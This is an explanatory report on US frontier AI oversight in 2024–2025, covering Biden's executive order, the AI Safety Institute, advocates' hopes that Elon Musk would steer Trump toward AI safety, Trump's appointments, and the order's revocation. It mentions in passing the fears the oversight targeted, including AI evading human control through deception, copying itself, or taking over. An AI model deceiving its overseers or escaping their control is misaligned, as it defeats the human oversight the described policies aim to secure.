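# AI safety advocates' hopes for Elon Musk in the second Trump administration

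## What federal AI oversight existed in November 2024, and why Musk mattered to it

Donald Trump won a second term as US president on 5 November 2024. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had campaigned for Trump and spent heavily on the race. Musk had also warned for ten years that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Some people who shared that worry hoped he would use his closeness to Trump to protect the federal government's new and limited oversight of the most powerful AI models. Whether that hope was reasonable depends largely on what the oversight consisted of and who could dismantle it.

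Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People disagree sharply about how large it is, and some doubt the motives of those who warn of it. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, saw such warnings from industry as a ploy to get rules that would entrench the big companies, according to Time's *What Donald Trump's Win Means For AI*, published the week of the election.

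AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for measures against catastrophic AI risk. They include the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, and the Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks. Some want companies to stop training stronger models for a time, while others would settle for testing and disclosure. They focus largely on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Frontier oversight means the duties and powers that a government applies to those models, such as reporting, testing or review before release.

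### The Biden AI order

Most of the oversight of frontier AI models that existed in November 2024 stemmed from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order fills 36 printed pages, about two of which matter for frontier models. The rest covers civil rights, jobs, privacy and other subjects.

Biden's order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation model", which Paul, Weiss' *Commerce proposes rule to collect frontier AI and computing cluster data*, a law firm's note to clients, treats as the official name for what most people call frontier AI. The definition in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers large, general models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, powerful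 hacking, and "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last of these, a system escaping human control, is the fear that drives many safety advocates.

To get information about these models Biden turned to the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets a president demand reports from companies in order to judge whether American industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use model or meant to. The company had to disclose:

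- its training plans, and how it protected the training from intruders;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), and how the company guarded them;
- how the model had done in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a system.

Until the government had guidance for such tests, companies had to report any results they had on a few specified dangers, including biological weapons, software attacks and a model's ability to copy itself.

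Biden also set a temporary threshold, to apply until Commerce wrote its own. The reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full capacity, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model to the 10^26 threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical peak, so a few weeks is more realistic.

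In 2024 the reporting requirement applied to almost no companies. The Commerce Department's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The requirement mattered mostly for models that companies had yet to train.

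It had also not settled into a permanent form. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a standing rule, under which a company would notify the department every quarter of any training run or cluster over the threshold that it planned for the next six months, and then answer officials' questions within 30 days. The Biden administration never issued the final version, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* points out. (The group lobbies in Washington for AI safeguards.)

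These requirements only made companies disclose information. A company that reported an alarming test result had broken no rule by getting it, and the reporting section gave the government no power to stop a release. Critics still thought Biden had gone too far. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply crises and that Biden lacked the authority to extend it to AI. Some Republicans in Congress made the same complaint. The objection has some merit as a reading of the law, and it made the reporting requirement easy to attack for any successor who disliked it.

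The rest of the frontier work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement methods and technical standards. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for building AI systems safely, start developing benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas like hacking and biology, and set out procedures for red-team tests. NIST was to aim for "consensus industry standards", which are voluntary for companies.

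### The AI Safety Institute

The week Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to evaluate the most advanced models and help develop standards for testing them. Commerce said the institute would support the department's new responsibilities under the order, and the timing led many people to assume that the order had created it. Goldman (2024) wrote in *Think Donald Trump's AI policy plans are predictable?* that the order directed Commerce to set up the institute. NOTUS likewise reported in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* that Biden created it by executive order.

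The Commerce Department set up the institute under powers it already had, as Americans for Responsible Innovation explains. The order did not create the institute, and its text does not call for one. If it had, repealing the order would probably have ended the institute too. Instead, the institute would continue after a repeal until someone in the new administration decided otherwise, though it would lose much of its official reason for existing.

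The AI Safety Institute was small. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) counted about 30 employees in January 2025. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) two days after the election. It reported that the institute had $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, less than any of its sister institutes in Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore had announced.

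On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would let the institute's staff examine its major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Jackson (2024) noted at the time, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, that the agreements were not legally binding. The government had no penalty to threaten if a company stopped giving it access.

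Less than two weeks before the election, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for testing frontier models. It listed "system autonomy" among the risks to assess, along with hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The testing stayed voluntary. The institute was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, a deadline that fell in April 2025, three months into the next presidency.

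### What a president could end alone

In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the Biden AI order "on day one" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, a pledge quoted in *What Trump means for AI safety*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The Republican Party (2024) wrote repeal into its platform in July, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". In its place the party offered AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform made no other commitment on AI, as Euronews (2024) observed. Its complaints were about innovation and ideology, and it did not mention red-team tests or the AI Safety Institute, which left room to argue that Trump could keep some of the security work under another name.

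A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and Trump revoked Biden's on his first day in office. The reporting duty rested entirely on that order. Congress had given presidents the power to demand such reports but had never required them to use it, and there was no final rule that would have stayed in force after the order was revoked. The national security memorandum was also a presidential document, so a president could revoke it the same way.

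Shrinking or abolishing the institute would have taken a separate decision. The Center for AI Policy warned that "simple department-level action" could do either, because Commerce had created the institute by an internal administrative change, and the Commerce secretary answers to the president. Without the institute, the testing agreements would have had little meaning. Almost nothing was safe from a new president except finished work, such as the guidance NIST had already published, which anyone could keep using.

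Only Congress could give the institute a permanent mandate, or make reporting and testing legal duties that the next president could not cancel alone. Members of both parties were trying to secure the mandate. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4178* (2024), introduced in April, had cleared committee, and a House bill covered similar ground. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *From mitigating risks to ensuring industry leadership*, the two bills would probably limit Trump's ability to weaken or disband the institute. In October, a coalition that included OpenAI, Lockheed Martin and Carnegie Mellon University had written to congressional leaders asking them to act quickly. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, told Time that most Republicans supported the institute and saw it as an extension of American leadership in AI.

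So the politics were friendlier than the platform suggests. But no one was claiming that either bill would make testing compulsory for companies, and neither became law. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that Congress "failed to deliver any big legislative package" on AI. In June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a measure to establish the institute's successor in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

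### Musk before the election

So much depended on one person's choices that it mattered who that person listened to. Musk already had a long record on AI risk. In October 2014 he told students at MIT that AI needed regulatory controls and called it possibly the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. The next year he co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and provided its first funding, with the declared aim of protecting the world from runaway superintelligence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. That July he launched his own AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

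Musk also backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans against catastrophic harm, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and much of the industry fought it. Musk endorsed it in August 2024, saying he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. His endorsement is stronger evidence of conviction than his speeches, because his own company, xAI, stood to fall under the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

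In October 2024, Musk told an investment forum in Riyadh that AI was "most likely going to be great" and that there was "some chance, which could be, 10 to 20%, that it goes bad", as quoted by Quartz. This is less specific than the figure people most often attach to him, a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction. *Shocking statement from Musk* (Proto Thema, 2024) connects the remark to his warning some months earlier about AI "wiping out" humanity, so he clearly had extinction in mind, but "goes bad" could also include much less severe outcomes. *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) notes that Musk was raising billions of dollars for xAI in the same weeks.

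Musk's role in the campaign made these opinions politically important. Musk gave more than $100 million to a pro-Trump political action committee, by Goldman's account, and promoted Trump on X, the social network Musk owns. By mid-November Musk was regularly involved in the transition and in line to run a new cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, told Goldman that Trump might simply ask Musk whom to put in charge of the AI Safety Institute.

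Transformer reported that shortly before the election, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson he "would certainly push for" a regulatory body with some insight into what AI companies were doing, one that could "ring the alarm bell". The closest federal equivalents were Biden's reporting requirement and the institute, and Trump had already promised to cancel the order that created the reporting requirement. Musk also had a stake in the rules, because xAI would owe the government the same reports as its rivals if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) warned that his views on regulation might now owe more to self-interest than to philosophy, and that conflicts of interest would deeply compromise any part he took in AI decisions.

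## November 2024: who hoped Musk would defend AI safety, and on what grounds

In the weeks after the election, a few people made forecasts about what Musk might do for AI safety. Max Tegmark said he hoped Musk would help, and one advocacy group tried to get Musk a job in the White House. News coverage often did not distinguish the forecasts from Tegmark's hope and the group's campaign, neither of which was a claim that Musk was likely to help.

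### The forecasts

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg technology columnist and critic of Musk, made the firmest forecast. In *Musk's AI nightmares could blunt Trump's tech ambitions*, which ran in the Anchorage Daily News, she wrote that if Trump rescinded the Biden AI order, readers should expect a replacement that "doesn't look too different". Companies would still have to run safety checks on their models. This would have been stricter than Biden's order, which required only disclosure.

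Olson based the forecast on her view that Musk would put ideology and ego before money. She pointed to his purchase of Twitter, which had lost much of its value but won him influence among Republicans and with Trump. Looser AI rules would help his competitors as much as they helped xAI, so in her view he had more to gain from acting on his beliefs. The forecast depended on Musk getting into a position to shape national rules. Olson did not welcome that prospect, writing that his fears about AI did not make him "a safe pair of hands" and citing the spread of racist abuse and conspiracy theories on Twitter since he bought it.

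Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was more optimistic. He told Time that if Musk was making suggestions about AI, "I expect it to go well", though he added that the many appointments still to come made things harder to predict. Hendrycks was also the safety adviser at Musk's company xAI, so he probably knew more about Musk's views than anyone else who commented that month, but he also had more reason than most to speak well of them.

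Adam Thierer said that Trump might ask Musk whom to bring in at the AI Safety Institute, and told Goldman this would be "a really interesting moment". He was raising an odd possibility rather than making a forecast, and it applied only if the institute survived. Thierer was also no ally of the safety advocates. *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024), an analysis from his own think tank, the R Street Institute, describes California's SB 1047 as a response to "Terminator"-like scenarios and mentions Musk only as the owner of X.

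Many others expected federal oversight of AI to weaken. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted stronger federal rules, predicted "minimal federal AI oversight in the immediate future" two days after the election. Its *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024) named Musk as the one important exception among Trump's allies in technology, but the center evidently did not think one exception would be enough. Adam Aft, a technology lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told Goldman that the institute was among the parts of Biden's AI policy most likely to go. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly told Time that Trump's side almost certainly saw the federal institute as a drag on innovation. Some people expected Musk himself to loosen the rules. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many in the AI world thought Musk and Vance together would clear the way for human-level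 AI during Trump's term.

### Tegmark in Lisbon

Tegmark's comments got the most attention. He spoke at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon in the second week of November, and gave interviews to the Guardian and Euronews around that time. On 12 November, PYMNTS's *Musk's Influence on AI Safety Could Lead to Stricter Standards* (2024) summarized his view that Musk's closeness to Trump could lead to tougher standards, especially for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at mental work in general.

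Davies reported in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race* that Tegmark told Euronews Republicans instinctively tend to oppose all regulation, and that much would depend on whether Trump followed that instinct or listened to Musk. As grounds for hope in Musk, Tegmark cited his support for SB 1047, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google had not supported.

At a panel on AI at the same conference, Olson asked Tegmark whether Musk's views might shape Trump's approach. "I hope so," Tegmark answered, according to Nextgov's *What Trump 2.0 means for tech and AI regulation*. He said leaders were already against being replaced by machines but needed to learn that it could happen. He hoped Musk could get Trump to see that it was against America's security interests for American companies to build something they might lose control of within two years.

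Tegmark hoped Musk would use his access to the president to educate Trump about AI. He wanted binding national safety standards, which went far beyond what the federal government had in place in November 2024 and what Musk had publicly asked of Trump. He imagined the United States and China each adopting standards without a treaty, to protect themselves from their own companies, and then pressing their allies to follow. He was not counting on Musk to save Biden's AI order, which he told Euronews was "quite weak regulation" whose repeal would make little difference.

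Others stated the hope more strongly when they repeated it. About a week later, Axios wrote that advocates like Tegmark were "counting on Musk" to push for tight controls on AI.

Richard Schiff, an actor from the television drama *The West Wing* who spoke on another panel in Lisbon, was less hopeful. He called Musk the "shadow vice president" and concluded that the tech industry would get whatever it wanted and that regulation was probably not on the way.

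### The petition

On 11 November, six days after the election, Americans for Responsible Innovation launched a petition asking Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI, a post that did not exist. The group's announcement, *New Campaign Calls for Musk's Appointment as Advisor on AI* (MacKenzie), described it as a position from which Musk could shape federal strategy. The group set up a website, AppointMusk.com, and aimed for 10,000 signatures within a month.

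The petition was written to please both Trump and Musk. According to Fox Business' *Petition calls for Trump admin to appoint Musk as AI adviser*, it said that nobody was better equipped than Musk to help the administration "make America lead on AI", a phrase close to Trump's own slogan. It praised Musk as an entrepreneur and thinker before mentioning his concern about "existential and catastrophic risks". It also cited his recent call for regulators to have some insight into the big AI companies' work. The petition acknowledged that Musk owned an AI company, but said he would be "an invaluable asset" if there were proper mechanisms to handle conflicts of interest.

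Doug Calidas, one of the group's leaders, explained the choice to the Associated Press in a story that ABC News ran as *The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations*. He said the group thought Musk had a fairly sophisticated understanding of both the opportunities and the risks of advanced AI.

The petition makes more sense as a small bet than as a prediction, since a group confident that Musk would take charge of AI policy anyway would have had little reason to campaign for it. It took few resources, it might flatter Musk into taking an interest, and it gave a safety group something friendly to say to an incoming administration that distrusted safety groups. Within days Trump gave Musk a different job, as co-leader of DOGE with the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy.

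The Center for AI Safety also looked for friends around Trump. Its newsletter *The Trump Circle on AI Safety*, sent on 19 November, called Musk the most prominent AI safety advocate close to the president-elect and collected what it called promising remarks from others:

- Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's choice for health secretary, wanted treaties on AI to "protect humanity".
- Tulsi Gabbard, the choice for director of national intelligence, compared the use of AI as a weapon to the nuclear arms race.
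- Mike Waltz, the choice for national security adviser, wanted "some regulatory structure" in place before AI had its full breakout.
- Ramaswamy thought that developers should be liable for harm their algorithms did to other people.

The newsletter also mentioned Tucker Carlson and Trump's daughter Ivanka. Of the people it listed, Waltz had the most relevant job, and his remark was the closest to what safety advocates wanted. Kennedy's job had little to do with frontier models, and Ramaswamy's point about liability could apply to any software.

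One reader commented that the newsletter should have disclosed Hendrycks's role at xAI, and that it had left out Musk's interest in deregulation and his business stake in AI. The complaint about disclosure was fair, because the newsletter's assessment of Musk came from an organization whose director advised his company.

### Hopes that did not rest on Musk

Some people thought Trump might keep part of the frontier work whatever Musk did. Samuel Hammond, the think-tank economist who had told Time that most Republicans supported the institute, made the case before the election in *The EA case for Trump 2024*. The essay was addressed to effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. Hammond had sat on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration that the Trump campaign did not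 officially endorse, and he reported that the people there took AGI and its risks seriously. After the election, he told Time he would not be surprised if a Trump order kept or even expanded the core national security provisions of Biden's.

Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, went further in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, on his site Hyperdimensional. He argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to deal with catastrophic risk. In his view, the Biden administration had turned many Republicans against the whole subject of AI risk by tying it to bias, the environment and most of its other causes. He thought a Republican administration could set those causes aside, hire good technical people to study the serious dangers, and work with the leading companies. Musk had a small part in this argument. Ball wrote that Trump had "almost certainly" heard a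 good case for worrying about major AI risks because he spent time with Musk.

Ball said he was describing an opportunity, not making a prediction. He thought the outcome depended partly on whether safety advocates, most of whom leaned left, could make narrow alliances with people they otherwise disliked. He also thought catastrophic risk warranted scientific study but did not yet justify strict regulation, so even the outcome he considered good would have disappointed Tegmark.

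Some people who worked on AI safety expected Republicans to resist rules that bound companies, so they advised colleagues to favor projects that also served national security, such as tracking smuggled chips or protecting AI labs from spies. They thought Musk might help in an unpredictable administration, but their advice was usable even if he did nothing.

### What had to be true

People who did place their hopes in Musk rarely set out the whole argument. Pieced together from what they said, it has five premises:

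1. Musk really believes that AI could destroy humanity or escape its control.
2. He will make the subject a priority now that he has power.
3. Trump listens to him about AI in particular.
4. He will ask for the kind of oversight that safety advocates want.
5. When other advisers object, Trump will side with Musk.

The hope depended on all five assumptions being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. Someone could therefore find every assumption plausible and still be right to expect the hope to fail.

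**Musk's belief in the risk** was the best-supported ground for hope. The evidence included his private conduct as well as his speeches and his support for SB 1047. He had tried to buy the AI lab DeepMind to keep it away from Google, according to The Hill's *Petition urges Trump to make Musk special adviser on AI*. Olson described his falling-out with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, by Musk's account, called him a "species-ist" for siding with human consciousness over machines. In 2022 he told engineers at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that they had to succeed "before the AI takes over". If he had only been posing, he probably would not have kept it up for a decade in front of his own staff.

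In *How will Trump 2.0 impact AI?*, technology podcast host Taylor Owen granted that Musk may once have had legitimate concerns about unchecked AGI, but thought he now seemed more worried about political bias in AI than about existential risk.

**Whether Musk would make AI safety a priority** was much less clear. Supporters could cite his promise to Carlson that he would push for a regulator, and Olson's theory that he cared about ideology more than money. But the job he accepted served a different one of his ideologies. Owen pointed out that DOGE's mandate was to cut a third of the federal budget, and argued that with this goal Musk would probably value AI as a way to do people's jobs at lower cost, and would have less interest in setting up a new agency to guard against it. Musk might also lack the time. He ran several companies, and Fox Business noted in its report on the petition that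 some Tesla investors had already argued he was too distracted to deserve his pay package.

Musk clearly had general access to Trump. In his victory speech, Trump paid Musk a long tribute, and AFP's *What will Trump 2.0 mean for US tech?* (2024) quoted him as saying "A star is born: Elon!" Trump also seemed open to concerns about AI safety. Earlier in the year, he had called AI "very dangerous" and "so scary" in a television interview. In June he had mentioned the idea that AI might "go rogue" and overpower humanity, though Time noted that he took care not to present this as his own view.

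There was very little evidence that Trump consulted Musk about AI risk, though. Ball's "almost certainly" was an inference from the time they spent together. In the most specific report of a role for Musk in AI policy, which Goldman relayed in December, Axios said that Trump was considering an AI "czar" and that Musk was likely to work closely with whoever got the job. The czar's instructions would be to keep America at the forefront of AI and to help DOGE use AI to find waste and fraud, neither of which had anything to do with catastrophic risk.

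Musk's access to Trump might not last, either. An Axios newsletter sent just after the election said that Trump often changed his mind, and that who was influencing him, and when, would matter more than any stated policy. Less than two weeks later, Axios reported signs that Musk was pushing his influence too far. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, based his forecast on what Trump and Vance had said themselves "rather than their advisors". Brundage expected Trump to repeal or amend the Biden AI order.

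Observers disagreed about what Musk would ask for. There was good evidence for hope, since he had backed a bill that imposed real duties, and the Center for AI Policy quoted his view that government should regulate AI "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk". But Axios argued that Musk, though he feared runaway superintelligence, was also campaigning against "woke" AI and had built xAI around a promise to drop guardrails against hate speech and misinformation.

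Musk's concern about dangerous AI could conflict with his opposition to censorship. Axios gave the example of the Department of Energy, which was working with Anthropic to check that its Claude models would not help people build nuclear weapons. Musk had warned about this sort of danger. Companies address it by making the model refuse certain requests, and they use much the same methods to stop a model from producing racist abuse. Musk and others on the right called such measures censorship. An administration that attacked guardrails in general could easily damage the ones Musk would want to keep.

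This objection was serious but not fatal, because it is possible to test whether models help with weapons without regulating their political views. Olson expected a similar approach, with safety checks kept and rules on what chatbots may say relaxed. The main difficulty was that Musk would have to make that distinction himself and explain it to allies who mostly knew "AI safety" as a progressive cause.

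The hope that Musk would win against rival advisers was the hardest part to defend. Vance was already suspicious of the industry's warnings about AI. The investor Peter Thiel, who had served on Trump's 2016 transition team, had said in May that any government able to govern AI would have a "global totalitarian character". CSET's *What Donald Trump's Victory Means for AI Policy, Chips and AI Development* quoted Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that Trump's victory "felt like a boot off the throat". Goldman's list of people who might influence Trump on AI also included the investors David Sacks and Shaun Maguire, and Jacob Helberg, an adviser at the software company Palantir.

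Musk had outspent Andreessen and Thiel. Andreessen had given about $3.3 million to Trump's campaign, the Republican Party and a pro-Trump political action committee, according to Time, a small fraction of what Musk gave. But Andreessen and Thiel were asking for what the Republican platform already promised, while Musk would have had to persuade Trump to make an exception. Chloe Autio, an AI policy consultant, asked Goldman how things would work out with "so many powerful men with egos" in one room.

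### What worried people about Musk succeeding

Other critics worried less that Musk would fail than about what he would do with the power if he got it. Their most common concern was his own business. Semafor's *Elon Musk is tech's big winner in the US election* said that he wanted to win the race to AGI and suggested that xAI might now get special treatment in the industry's search for electricity.

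In Sharon Goldman's *Elon Musk's budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a 'dangerous combination'* (December 2024), the lawyer Richard Schoenstein said that Musk could steer government contracts to xAI and push the government to crack down on OpenAI and Anthropic. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, a critic of Trump, had written in the Financial Times that owning xAI gave Musk a serious conflict of interest in setting AI policy for every American company. xAI's new data center in Memphis also depended on federal decisions. It needed 150 megawatts from a federal power authority whose board the president appoints, and the Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing a complaint about its gas turbines.

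The rule that bars federal employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances did not apply to Musk and Ramaswamy. Richard Painter, formerly chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Goldman that Trump had probably made DOGE an advisory body so that the two men could avoid this rule and keep their assets. Painter added that advisory bodies still had to open their meetings and records to the public. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy noted that this kind of conflict of interest predated Musk, since Eric Schmidt had chaired a national commission on AI in 2018 while still an adviser to Google's parent company.

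Self-interest could push Musk toward weak rules, which would spare xAI, or toward strict ones, which would slow the rivals he was already fighting in court. This was awkward for safety advocates, because even a sincere proposal from him for frontier oversight would look suspicious. Gary Peters, a Democratic senator who worked on AI bills, told the Associated Press that people should take advice from anyone with a strong financial interest in a technology "with a grain of salt".

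Haileleol Tibebu of the University of Illinois warned in *How Elon Musk's Influence Could Shift US AI Regulation* (2024) that if Musk persuaded Trump to adopt standards aimed at existential risk, the government might neglect harms that AI was already causing. Companies could then deploy AI quickly in areas such as manufacturing and logistics without adequate safeguards for the people affected. Olson shared part of this concern, worrying that Musk and Trump would treat efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in AI as censorship.

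There was good reason to expect those protections to suffer, but Musk's interest in extinction risk was probably not the main threat to them. Trump had promised to repeal the Biden AI order, which would remove its civil rights sections. Hendrycks told Time that the parts on racial discrimination and inequality were "not as much Trump's style". Those parts were likely to be dropped whether or not Musk persuaded Trump to worry about superintelligence.

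## The appointments and the end of the Biden AI order, December 2024 to January 2025

Trump filled the main White House posts on AI in December 2024 and canceled the Biden AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Musk held none of those posts. People who had hoped Musk would defend frontier oversight could still ask whether he had helped choose the appointees and whether he could have saved the order.

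### Who got the AI jobs

The best evidence that Musk had a say in choosing the White House AI czar comes from before Trump made his choice. Axios' *Trump eyes AI czar* (2024) reported on 26 November that transition officials expected Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy to have "significant input" into the decision, but ruled out Musk for the job. The position would not need Senate approval, so the appointee could start at once.

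On 5 December Trump gave the job to David Sacks, a San Francisco investor and podcast host, and added cryptocurrency to it. Sacks had been chief operating officer of PayPal, the payments company that Musk and Peter Thiel helped found. Trump (2024), in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*, told Sacks to make America "the clear global leader in both areas" and to steer the country away from "Big Tech bias and censorship". Trump did not mention safety in the statement. The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that Sacks would do the job part-time while staying at his venture capital fund, and expected him to oppose rules that might stifle AI.

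Sacks's statements about AI risk had varied. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's nightmare*, described posts, since reportedly deleted, in which he found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's mission to build AGI and called it "a reason for concern" to the extent that it might succeed. But when Biden signed the AI order in 2023, Sacks mourned the end of what he called "a completely free and unregulated market for software development". His fund, Craft Ventures, had also invested an undisclosed sum in Musk's xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. His unease about AGI therefore coincided with a business interest, much as Musk's did. Goldman thought both men's comments were too nuanced to indicate what they would do.

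Trump announced the rest of the team on 22 December. Sriram Krishnan became senior policy adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had greeted Trump's victory with relief. Krishnan's appointment caused an uproar among some Trump supporters over immigration, as Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024) explained, rather than over his views on AI.

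Krishnan made his clearest recorded statement on AI risk later, at a summit in India in 2026, when he told the European Union to be "less focused on governance and less focused on doomerism", a dismissive word for the belief that AI may end in catastrophe. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, quotes the remark in a hostile profile of him. It also notes that he liked to repeat Sacks's advice on how Washington should treat technology companies: "let them cook".

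Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to direct the science office, had the most government experience. According to the American Institute of Physics, he had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and later the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. When Trump picked him, he was managing director of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Transformer described him as closely linked to Thiel and counted the whole team as dismissive of AI safety. It quoted nothing from Kratsios himself about catastrophic risk, so the case against him at that point rested mostly on his associations.

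### Musk's part in the choices

Sacks and Krishnan were associates of both Musk and Andreessen. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Andreessen Horowitz helped finance the purchase and sent Krishnan to assist. Krishnan spent time in what Axios called the "war room" with friends of Musk's, including Sacks. Musk and Andreessen disagreed about AI regulation, but they shared investments and friends, so it is misleading to describe them as leaders of rival camps around Trump.

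There is still no good evidence that Musk picked any of the three. Krishnan later said that Sacks had recruited him. Benzinga's *Trump Taps Sriram Krishnan As Senior AI Advisor* (2024) reported in its headline that Musk agreed Krishnan was the "right man for the topic and the time", but Trump had already announced the decision when Musk commented. Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024) reported that Kratsios had been helping to lead technology policy for the transition, so he had little need for Musk's help to get a post. Andreessen reportedly helped with staffing across the administration.

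If Musk had the "significant input" that the transition officials expected, he used it to support Sacks, or at least did not use it to get someone who worried about existential risk into the White House. If he did not, he had less influence over AI policy than his admirers assumed. The first explanation seems more likely for Sacks's appointment, given their long friendship and Sacks's stake in xAI. Musk may also have thought that a friend who distrusted OpenAI was good enough.

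The appointments left Musk without a formal role in AI policy. His job was at DOGE, which gave him a say over budgets and staff across the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the November petition, had asked Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI. Trump created nearly the same post, Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, but gave it to Sacks.

### Two orders in four days

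Trump revoked the Biden AI order on 20 January. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), or Executive Order 14148, canceled 78 orders and memorandums from the Biden years. The AI order was number 59, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank.

Trump gave no reason for canceling the AI order in particular. His introduction attacked diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and artificial intelligence appeared only in the title of the order he was revoking. Two further instructions mattered for AI, though:

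- The heads of the president's domestic and economic policy councils were to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, then rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit.
- The national security adviser was to review every national security memorandum that Biden had issued and recommend within 45 days which ones to cancel. That put Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI, which had given the AI Safety Institute its testing assignments, under review.

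As national security adviser, Mike Waltz would advise on whether to keep the memorandum. He had once said he wanted "some regulatory structure" for AI, and he was the safety advocates' best prospect in the new government apart from Musk.

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, this one entirely about AI. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14179, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, the economy and national security. Trump then set three tasks:

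1. Sacks, Waltz and the president's science assistant, the post meant for Kratsios, were to look through all actions taken under the Biden AI order and identify any that might conflict with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. Where that took time, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.
2. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two Biden memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI.
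3. The same three officials had 180 days, until late July, to write an AI action plan.

Trump's order of 20 January 2025 revoked Biden's AI order, but people often credit his second order instead, a mistake the White House encouraged. The second order contains no clause revoking Biden's and treats it as already revoked. Trump also told Congress in March 2025, in a letter that the White House sent to the House speaker, that the order of 20 January had revoked Biden's. Yet the White House's fact sheet for the second order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), listed the revocation first among the things that "today's executive order" did. Trump repeated that claim in December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

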